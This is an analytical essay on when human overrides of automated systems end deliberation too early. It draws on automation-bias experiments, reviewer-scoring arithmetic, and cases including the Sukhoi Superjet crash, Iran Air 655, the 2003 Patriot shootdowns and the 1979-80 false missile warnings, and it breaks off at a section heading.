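# Human override of automated decisions: when an authority's intervention ends deliberation too early, and which review procedures prevent it

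## What an override is, and when it ends an inquiry too early

An override is a decision by an authorised person to reject or change the output of an automated system. Examples include a pilot silencing an alarm and a judge setting aside a computed risk score. Institutions grant this power because people sometimes notice when automated systems make mistakes. But an override also tends to end the inquiry. Once someone with authority has decided, others stop looking, and evidence that turns up a minute later may not reach anyone who can still act on it.

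An override can end an inquiry within seconds, as a crash in Indonesia shows. On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet, a new Russian regional airliner, left Jakarta on a demonstration flight with 45 people aboard, including a potential customer's representative in the spare cockpit seat. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee gives the timings from the flight recorders. At about 6,000 feet the terrain warning system sounded "terrain ahead, pull up" and then, six times, "avoid terrain". The co-pilot asked what it was. Ten seconds after the first warning, the captain switched the system off and said "may be ... data base", apparently meaning that the stored map was wrong. Twenty-eight seconds later the aircraft hit Mount Salak, killing everyone aboard. Test pilots who re-flew the last minutes in a simulator found that the crew could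 have escaped by acting up to 24 seconds after the first warning, which was 14 seconds after the captain switched the system off.

He had been lead test pilot when the manufacturer certified the aircraft's terrain and traffic warning equipment (Lacagnina, 2013, *Circle of Confusion*). He had some reason for his guess, since he had shown his guest the terrain display two minutes earlier and it had probably shown nothing of concern. But he could have climbed and turned first and looked into the database afterwards. Switching the system off silenced the warning but also removed the terrain picture from the pilots' screens, which made his guess harder to test. For the next 20 seconds, neither pilot spoke to the other.

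### Approval, veto and the person who decides

Approving an output lets it take effect, while vetoing it stops it without replacing it. A veto is the simplest kind of override. An examiner who replaces a computed grade also overrides the output, but is then responsible for getting the new grade right.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the output is blocked in the first design and takes effect in the second, so the two typically fail in different ways. An approver with a long queue may approve everything without checking it, while a watcher may notice a problem too late to stop it.

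Legislators have turned to human oversight as a safeguard in laws such as the European Union's AI Act, but putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person has control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that relying too much on a system can weaken the user's ability to control it meaningfully.

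Each party's role also matters. Someone in an advisory role assesses evidence and states a view, but only someone in a decisional role has the power and duty to settle the matter, whatever the advice. In the Superjet, the co-pilot could advise and the warning system could alert, but the captain decided. The preparation of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a more orderly example. Its Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate, and the Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had ultimate responsibility for the text.

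If the person responsible for a decision always follows the system's recommendation, regardless of what other information is available, then a system meant only to advise is in practice making the decision.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call that drift automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, against other available evidence. The classic experiment on it, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), used a simple flight simulator. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes more fully a study that matches it in design and results.

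Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which action to take. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events across the trials, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

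The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%. Students without any aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Failures of this kind are omission errors: the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Commission errors happen when a person follows a wrong instruction, and these were more frequent still. Students obeyed 3.92 of the six false prompts, about 65%, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have exposed each one. Almost a quarter of them obeyed all six. (The discussion in Skitka's NASA report also gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events, which does not fit 2.44 misses out of six and looks like a slip.)

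Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, Skitka reports an average of 88.67 correct responses for students with the aid and 83.68 for those without it. The abstract says that the unaided group outperformed the aided one, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Compared with the unaided students, the aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it did not. An employer who looked at the total would reasonably keep the aid, but the losses came on the events that are the reason to have a person there.

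*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a "cognitive heuristic" account and an "overtrust" account of why people do this. Roughly, people may use the machine's answer as a shortcut to avoid the work of checking, or they may think the machine is better than it is. The students' answers to a questionnaire fit the shortcut account better. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who had used it estimated 81% on average, so they followed it even though they underrated it. Those who made more errors were also more likely to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

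Pilots, who have more training and more at stake than students, also did badly in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco that Aviation Today described in *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting system then displayed a false fire message, virtually all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

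Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces these errors, using another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The co-pilot in each pair shared the monitoring and also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Some students were told in training that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction. Neither the second person, the order to verify, nor the on-screen reminder made a measurable difference to either type of error. Only teaching students about automation bias itself helped. It brought commission errors down to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. This was one laboratory task with student volunteers, but the result should worry any institution that relies on a second signature as its safeguard.

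Those aids were simple, and the experiments are more than 25 years old. For current AI systems, Bengio and colleagues report that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated, and that the bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. The size of the effect in ordinary work is harder to estimate, because researchers have little access to records of real use and long-term studies are scarce. Bengio and colleagues also mention an unproven proposal called "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily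 on AI.

### Rejecting a sound answer

The Superjet's captain made the opposite mistake by dismissing a correct warning. Such cases are not rare, though someone who knows only the literature on automation bias might expect them to be.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on whether people reject good advice because of how taking it would look, even when their image has no material consequences. Participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and could revise their first answers after seeing its recommendation. The treatment group followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the control group, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower, at 78.2%. Each additional refusal therefore lost about 0.6 of a correct answer (2.7 ÷ 4.5). Since the AI was right 85% of the time, the answers people gave in place of the AI's were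 right only about 25% of the time (85% minus 60 points).

Laboratory results on predictions about criminal defendants are similar. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted better than people who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. They departed from the recommendations often enough to lose part of the benefit.

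If an institution tells its staff to trust the machine less, they will obey fewer wrong outputs but reject more right ones. Telling them to trust it more has the reverse effect. An institution would want its staff to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and some evidence suggests that the way advice is presented can help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping human raters check facts, on items where the AI had limited confidence in its own verdict. Some forms of help benefited raters most when the AI was right but hurt them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing raters only the evidence, alongside search results, worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, a difference too small to count as an improvement. This approach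 resembles cognitive forcing, which makes people form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer.

### Scoring a reviewer

A reviewer improves on a machine if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two answers, and 100 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 80, of which 30 were wrong and 50 were right. The 30 are corrective overrides, which replace a wrong output with a right one, and the other 50 are harmful overrides, which do the reverse.

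| | Output was right | Output was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer let it stand | 850 | 70 | 920 |
| Reviewer overrode it | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

After the review, 70 of the machine's errors remain and the reviewer has added 50. That makes 120 errors, where the machine alone would have made 100.

This can happen even with a capable reviewer. This one corrected 30% of the wrong outputs and made only 5.6% of the right ones wrong, which suggests an ability to tell them apart. But right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so review improves accuracy only if the share of wrong outputs corrected is more than nine times the share of right outputs spoiled. Equivalently, more than half of all overrides must be corrective, and here 37.5% are.

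*Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same two rates for a model that revises its own diagnoses as it gathers more evidence. In one condition, 45.91% of predictions that began wrong became right, and 11.78% of those that began right became wrong. At these rates, revision reduces errors overall only if more than about 20% of the first answers are wrong. If a human reviewer had the same rates and faced the 1,000 recommendations in the table, the reviewer would correct 46 errors and introduce 106, leaving 160 in total. A reviewer who once reduced the number of errors can therefore increase it after the machine improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

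This scoring treats all errors as equally bad, and often they aren't. The same 80 overrides are a net gain if each machine error the reviewer corrects would have done more than five-thirds as much damage as each error the reviewer adds. A hospital might accept them if the corrected errors were missed tumours and the new ones were needless scans.

The bigger obstacle is that calculating the score requires all four cells of the table. An institution that logs only its overrides cannot see the 70 errors its reviewer approved, which is where automation bias would show. And for many decisions nobody learns the right answer; a court that detains a defendant, for example, does not find out what he would have done if released.

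### The value of one more check

A harmful override may follow a careful inquiry that simply went wrong, and a lucky guess may have been reckless. So the score cannot reveal whether someone stopped too soon. Premature closure means treating a question as settled while one more check could still change the decision and would cost less than its expected saving. (Since 2026 there has been a cousin of this idea for machines, "ambiguity collapse", which Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use for language models that settle an open term such as "hate speech" on one meaning; the concern here is with people who do the like.)

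For example, an officer must decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and the evidence so far puts the probability that it is at 0.6. Attacking a harmless aircraft and sparing a hostile one are equally harmful, at 100 units each. The officer can run one more check, which is right 90% of the time whether the aircraft is hostile or harmless.

If the officer acts at once, the better choice is to treat the aircraft as hostile. That choice has a 0.4 probability of being wrong and an expected loss of 40.

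If the officer checks first, a result of "hostile" raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 0.6 to 0.93 (0.54 divided by 0.58), and a result of "harmless" lowers it to 0.14 (0.06 divided by 0.42). Either way, the officer does best to act on the result, which is wrong one time in ten. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by 30, to 10, and the officer should wait for it if the loss from the delay is less than 30. If that loss would have been 5, an officer who fires without checking has ended the inquiry too early, even if the aircraft turns out to be hostile.

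The same arithmetic shows when to stop checking. If the initial probability had been 0.95, a result of "harmless" would have lowered it only to 0.68. The officer would still treat the aircraft as hostile, so the check would have no value. Now suppose the officer who started at 0.6 has made the first check and considers a second, independent and equally good. Averaged over the possible results of the first check, the second has a value of only 1.8, because it lowers the expected loss from 10 to 8.2.

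Unequal stakes change both the expected losses and the best immediate choice. If attacking a harmless aircraft carries a loss of 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the best immediate choice is now to hold fire, with an expected loss of 60. The check reduces this to 46, so it is worth 14. In the Superjet, unequal stakes made the choice easier, because a needless climb would have taken a few minutes of a sales flight, and the captain's own "may be" suggests that he was not certain.

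Among other simplifications, the model counts only the value of the next check, which can mislead. At a starting probability of 0.95, a single check is worthless, so a person who considered only the next check would never begin. Yet two independent checks together are worth 3.1, because two "harmless" results would be enough to change the officer's mind.

A more serious gap is that the officer has to estimate the figure of 0.6, perhaps under stress and in seconds, and the answer depends on that estimate. An officer who feels 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60% will calculate that the check is worth nothing and will skip it, feeling justified. The formula doesn't protect against overconfidence because it takes the officer's confidence as given. The accuracy of the check and the harm from delay are usually guesses as well.

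Checks may also not be independent. If a second instrument uses the same sensor as the first, its agreement adds no evidence, but an officer who thinks it does will raise their confidence from 0.93 to 0.99 and feel entitled to stop. Something similar happened in the Superjet two minutes before the warnings, when the captain said there was no problem with terrain and his guest agreed that it was flat. According to Lacagnina, both remarks were probably based on the same terrain display, while the aircraft was heading towards flat country. The guest's agreement strengthened the captain's impression that the whole area was flat but gave him no new information.

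## The shooting down of Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers and missiles, tracked the airliner correctly throughout its seven-minute flight. The captain fired because his crew told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter and, near the end, that it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

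Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so strictly speaking the captain had no automated decision to override. But he acted on his crew's spoken reports instead of the system's measurements, which had the same result as a harmful override. Fogarty thought that a captain who had relied on the Aegis data alone might not have fired.

### From take-off to launch

When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. Intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and at least one F-14 had moved to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier. Three minutes into the flight, one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the captain and his staff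 were working.

The table uses Greenwich time and nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests a civil aircraft |
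| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Towards the end of this minute, reports of falling altitude begin |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The military code was probably a stray signal. Aircraft carry transponders, which reply to a radar's query with a code, and the airliner sent only an ordinary code of a type used by both civil and military aircraft. The supervisor's equipment picked up replies from one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. He left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the military code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, its signal carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions. Aegis never attached the military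 code to the airliner. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the tracks, queried the airliner again and got only the ordinary code. In the same minute, another operator labeled it "F-14" on the large screen.

The supervisor had also looked for the flight in the airline timetable, but it had left 27 minutes late.

About a minute after the F-14 report, an officer who had watched the aircraft climb slowly jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) to Captain Will Rogers and his air-warfare adviser. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. According to Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the inquiry, nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

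On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, two men judged that the aircraft was an airliner carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They remembered telling their tactical action officer, but he did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, also decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course and lack of radar emissions, and turned his attention elsewhere. Fogarty's timeline contains no message to Rogers about either judgement.

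Headquarters had agreed that Rogers could fire if he warned the aircraft first, but when it was 20 miles away he waited because the ship had picked up no emissions from a fighter's radar. The aircraft did not answer the warnings. Fogarty thought that the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the emergency channel. He also found the warnings ambiguous, since a pilot who heard one could not be sure which aircraft the ship meant.

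Rogers later listed 16 indicators behind his decision. Three were wrong: the military code, the falling altitude and an apparent manoeuvre into an attacking position. Most of the others were true but would have fit an airliner nearly as well. The aircraft was coming closer, it did not answer, nobody could see it, and the holiday warnings applied to any aircraft that left Bandar Abbas that morning. A long list of such indicators can feel conclusive even if it does little to distinguish an attacking aircraft from an airliner.

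### Scenario fulfilment

The tactical information coordinator made most of the reports that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. He feared that the gun battle was distracting his superiors, so he called out updates whenever the internal circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the mismatch. Based on their analysis, he suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who has accepted a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The coordinator had become convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and a dive would be consistent with an attack.

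This reconstruction is plausible, but it does not establish what the man was thinking, and the two specialists arrived only after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also offered more ordinary explanations. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude. Or he may have confused the two figures on his display. He remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, which would fit a mix-up.

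The crew's later recollections added to the confusion. Several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these recollections to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling through that height. Three other operators supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft had been descending, but Crowe doubted whether they had reached that belief independently.

This may have been premature closure, because the captain's air-warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. A five-second check would have let the airliner come about half a mile closer, a small distance given that the captain had already let it come eight miles inside his first firing point. It is less clear whether the correct altitude could have changed his decision. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent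 "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

The timing of the reports that the aircraft was descending is also uncertain. The coordinator testified that he reported a descent at 11 miles, but the aircraft was closer to 12 miles away when Rogers turned the firing key, according to the tapes, so that report would have come too late to affect his decision. Crowe, however, put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and the air-warfare adviser remembered hearing repeated reports. If Crowe's timing is right, there was time to check the altitude before deciding.

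### Blame, and the design of the display

Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the Navy. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the surface battle and letting an airliner fly into it. Crist had censured one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the censure in a memorandum published with Fogarty's report. Crowe had argued that a letter of censure was supposed to be private and that the publicity made this impossible.

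Carlson disagreed in public, writing that the cruiser had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was not its strong point, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that the admiral who let Rogers fire on the gunboats did not know that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters. The gun battle he allowed took up much of the attention needed for the later decision about the airliner. The United States eventually paid compensation without officially admitting wrongdoing, as EBSCO's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iranian Civilian Plane* notes.

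Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up the inquiry's leaked findings in its headline, but the design of the Aegis displays had made the crew's task harder. The large screens in front of the commanders could not show altitude in real time, so they had to find it among other figures on a smaller display. Crowe insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but he wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recommended further work on the displays to help with rapid decisions.

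Track numbers were another possible source of error. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted the Sides's number for it, 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft some 110 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds, while the aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes's report after the shooting gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though the tapes showed about 383. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no other aircraft shared the number 4131.

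The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a complex automated system fails. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, applies the idea to people who must approve AI outputs too quickly to control them. The idea only partly fits the operators of the Vincennes, because their machine had the right data.

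### Does stress make people settle too early?

Giora Keinan's *Decision making under stress* (1987) tested whether stress causes early decisions, which a single disaster cannot show. Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems with no time limit, on a computer that recorded which options they looked at before answering. One group expected electric shocks they believed they could control, another expected shocks they could not control, and a third faced no threat.

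Students in both threatened groups were more likely to answer before they had seen all the options, and they scanned the options less systematically. Believing that they could control the shocks made no measurable difference. Students who scanned poorly also tended to give wrong answers. Answering early in this way is close to premature closure as defined here, since the students had almost nothing to lose by looking at another option. They also had no time limit, so threat alone can shorten a search.

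Later work supports a harmful but modest effect of stress on decisions in general. Starcke and Brand (2016), in *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty*, pooled 32 studies with 1,829 participants and found that stressed people made worse and riskier choices, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. Most of those studies used gambling-like tasks, so they do not directly repeat Keinan's test of whether people look at every option.

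Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed a broader account for organisations in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They argued that a threatened group takes in less information, falls back on familiar responses and moves control towards the top. This can help if the threat is familiar but does harm if the situation has changed. Their paper drew together earlier research and did not test the account as a whole.

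The claim that threat restricts a group's use of information has held up better than the claim that it concentrates control. Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making Under Threat*, put groups through a management simulation and found the first effect but not the second. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found that higher-status members became more willing to take information from others under stress, although the theory suggests they would listen less. What happened aboard the Vincennes looks similar. Rogers kept the power to fire, but a petty officer gained influence because he thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak and inexperienced, and his superiors accepted what he called out. Listening more under stress does not necessarily make a leader's decisions safer, because the information may be wrong.

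The need for closure, which Kruglanski and Webster (1996) described in *Motivated Closing of the Mind*, could produce such errors. It is the desire for any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. People in this state "seize" on early information and then "freeze" on the conclusion it suggests. In experiments by Kruglanski and Freund (1983), time pressure made people rely more on what they learned first, but the effect was smaller when they expected to have to justify their judgement.

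The general pattern has considerable support, but its cause is less clear. Roets and colleagues (2008) argued that time pressure and noise also reduce people's capacity to think, so someone may stop deliberating early because they cannot process more, whether or not they want to stop. Making people answerable for their reasoning may help when they want to stop early, but an overloaded crew needs fewer tasks and clearer displays.

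### The Navy's response

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that Carlucci had announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Fogarty had recommended research on stress, and in 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Its researchers studied team training and built prototype displays for the officers who decide whether to fire.

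One panel listed the evidence for and against a proposed identification, and the assumptions needed to make the conflicting evidence fit. For Flight 655, it could have listed the military code as evidence for an F-14, and the steady climb and ordinary transponder code as evidence against. To keep the F-14 label, an officer would then have had to account for the climb. Other panels showed an aircraft's altitude over time and compared its behaviour with known patterns.

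*Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins, 1996) reports a trial in which eight experienced Navy teams worked through simulated coastal missions, with and without the prototype added to their usual system. With the prototype, the teams needed fewer conversations to clarify what was happening, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

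These results are encouraging, but they come from a small trial of the whole set of displays, so they don't show how much the list of evidence contributed. The programme was prompted by the shooting down of an airliner, and taking more defensive action against real threats is not the same as shooting at fewer airliners.

TADMUS researchers also worked on how officers decide whether to keep looking for evidence. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) taught officers to ask whether there was time for a delay, whether an error would have serious consequences and whether the situation was unusual. If all three held, the officer should look for evidence that conflicted with the current story and ask what would have to be true for the story to be correct. This is a rough way to calculate whether one more check is worthwhile, without probabilities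 that nobody in a combat information centre could supply. It still depends on the officer noticing that something is unusual.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries made nearly the opposite error. In March 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their battery lacked full communications with the wider air-defence network.

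Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The extra check only required waiting, but waiting would have seemed dangerous to a crew who believed a missile was coming at their radar.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was set to fire automatically, so an order to make the launchers ready caused it to launch. The operators were "on the loop", meaning that they supervised the system and had only a brief chance to stop it. In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the largely automatic operating style and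 called for more operator involvement.

The Patriot cases are examples of automation bias, while the crew of the Vincennes believed one another over their instruments. Telling crews to trust the machine more would have helped Rogers but made the Patriot problem worse.

### Real-time override as a safeguard

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argued in 2026 for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. His example is a white van in a combat zone that matches a vague report of a threat. If soldiers judge the van by systematic contextual cues, engineers can in principle build those cues into a model. Otherwise, the soldiers are relying on intuition under stress, a poor basis for killing someone. He therefore argues that commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians,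 and that operators should watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing.

The Vincennes case supports much of this. The crew had good data, but their discussion made it less accurate. Decisions made in advance also contributed, since a standing instruction to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" put the airliner in a hostile category before anyone had studied it. Crist later ordered that instruction corrected. In the Tornado case, the designers' criteria were wrong, and the crew were the last people who could have prevented the deaths. Santoro accepts that real-time oversight cannot reliably make up for a badly built system, but it may still be worth having when the design has failed.

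His proposed monitors could also notice a problem too late to save the crews of aircraft shot down by mistake. They can spot a drifting pattern only after the system has made several decisions, and the Tornado was the first aircraft that the Patriots shot down by mistake in that war.

Critics reply that combat produces situations no designer has prepared for. Santoro answers that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will also defeat a person under pressure. This is persuasive if the person sees only what the system sees, which is how he frames the override he rejects. It is weaker if someone has separate information or can get it. A person can ask another ship, question a classification that makes no sense, or decide that none of the available categories fits. The men on the Sides, whose ship was not in the gun battle, worked out the right answer from ordinary radar and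 transponder data, but their judgement did not reach Rogers.

The novelty argument is a reason to keep human judgement, but not to rely entirely on one captain's final approval. Holding fire also has risks. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and Rogers had that attack in mind. Crowe's recommendation for the Vincennes was narrower than what either side of the current debate proposes. He wanted the air-warfare adviser or the air-defence coordinator to confirm important reports, especially those that change the assessment just as the captain is about to fire. The Navy would decide on such a rule in advance, as Santoro wants, and a person would carry it out by checking the aircraft's altitude.

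## False missile warnings in the United States and the Soviet Union, 1979 to 1983

American nuclear forces already had a procedure for confirming warnings, similar to what Crowe wanted for the Vincennes, and several false alarms tested it between October 1979 and June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how the procedure worked and what happened when computer displays showed Soviet attacks that did not exist, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

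### From the sensors to the President

Infrared satellites would detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch. Ground radars would then detect the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from Soviet territory. The satellites and radars rely on different physical effects, so something that causes a false warning in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

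The data went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, in Nebraska; a post in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's reserve post in Maryland. The satellites and the newest submarine-missile radar sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and sent the results on. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could therefore compare NORAD's analysis of a possible submarine attack with the sensors' own data.

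If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference. Conferences had three levels, each bringing in more senior people. The counts cover January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
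| Missile attack | Also the President | 0 |

Missile display conferences took place about four times a day in 1979 and twelve times a day in the first half of 1980. NORAD's commander ended each one by judging whether the data showed a threat to North America. If he thought they might show one, a threat assessment conference followed, which could order measures to protect the forces. If NORAD had medium or high confidence in the warning, the call immediately became a missile attack conference, the last step, according to a Pentagon notification table published by the National Security Archive.

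NORAD's commander decided whether there was a threat and advised on how to respond. SAC's commander could send crews to their bombers and have them start the engines, but only the President could order an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked officers and officials whether one command should both assess an attack and manage the response. None of them wanted to combine the two jobs, because both would be done under extreme pressure and they called for different judgements. The senators admitted that this was an intuition with little formal study behind it, but recommended keeping the jobs separate.

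In March 1980, U.S. forces began taking precautions before officials had assessed a missile warning. Soviet forces had fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recorded the timing of the response in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, began rolling as the conference opened. The conference ended five minutes later because the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

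### The training scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass missile raid. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent it to the other command posts. The duty officers in Colorado could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in an account for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning did not fit the sensor data. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them approaching. Brown wrote that the conference had judged the warning false within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force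 Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. By either account, most of that time was spent confirming what people had begun to suspect in the first minute.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post, without the President aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces, but some popular accounts describe a larger response. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) states that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

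It is uncertain whether someone caused the alarm by loading the wrong tape, as newspapers reported. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but did not get the money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, records that NORAD got a $16 million test centre away from the live system after the alarm.

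### The faulty circuit of June 1980

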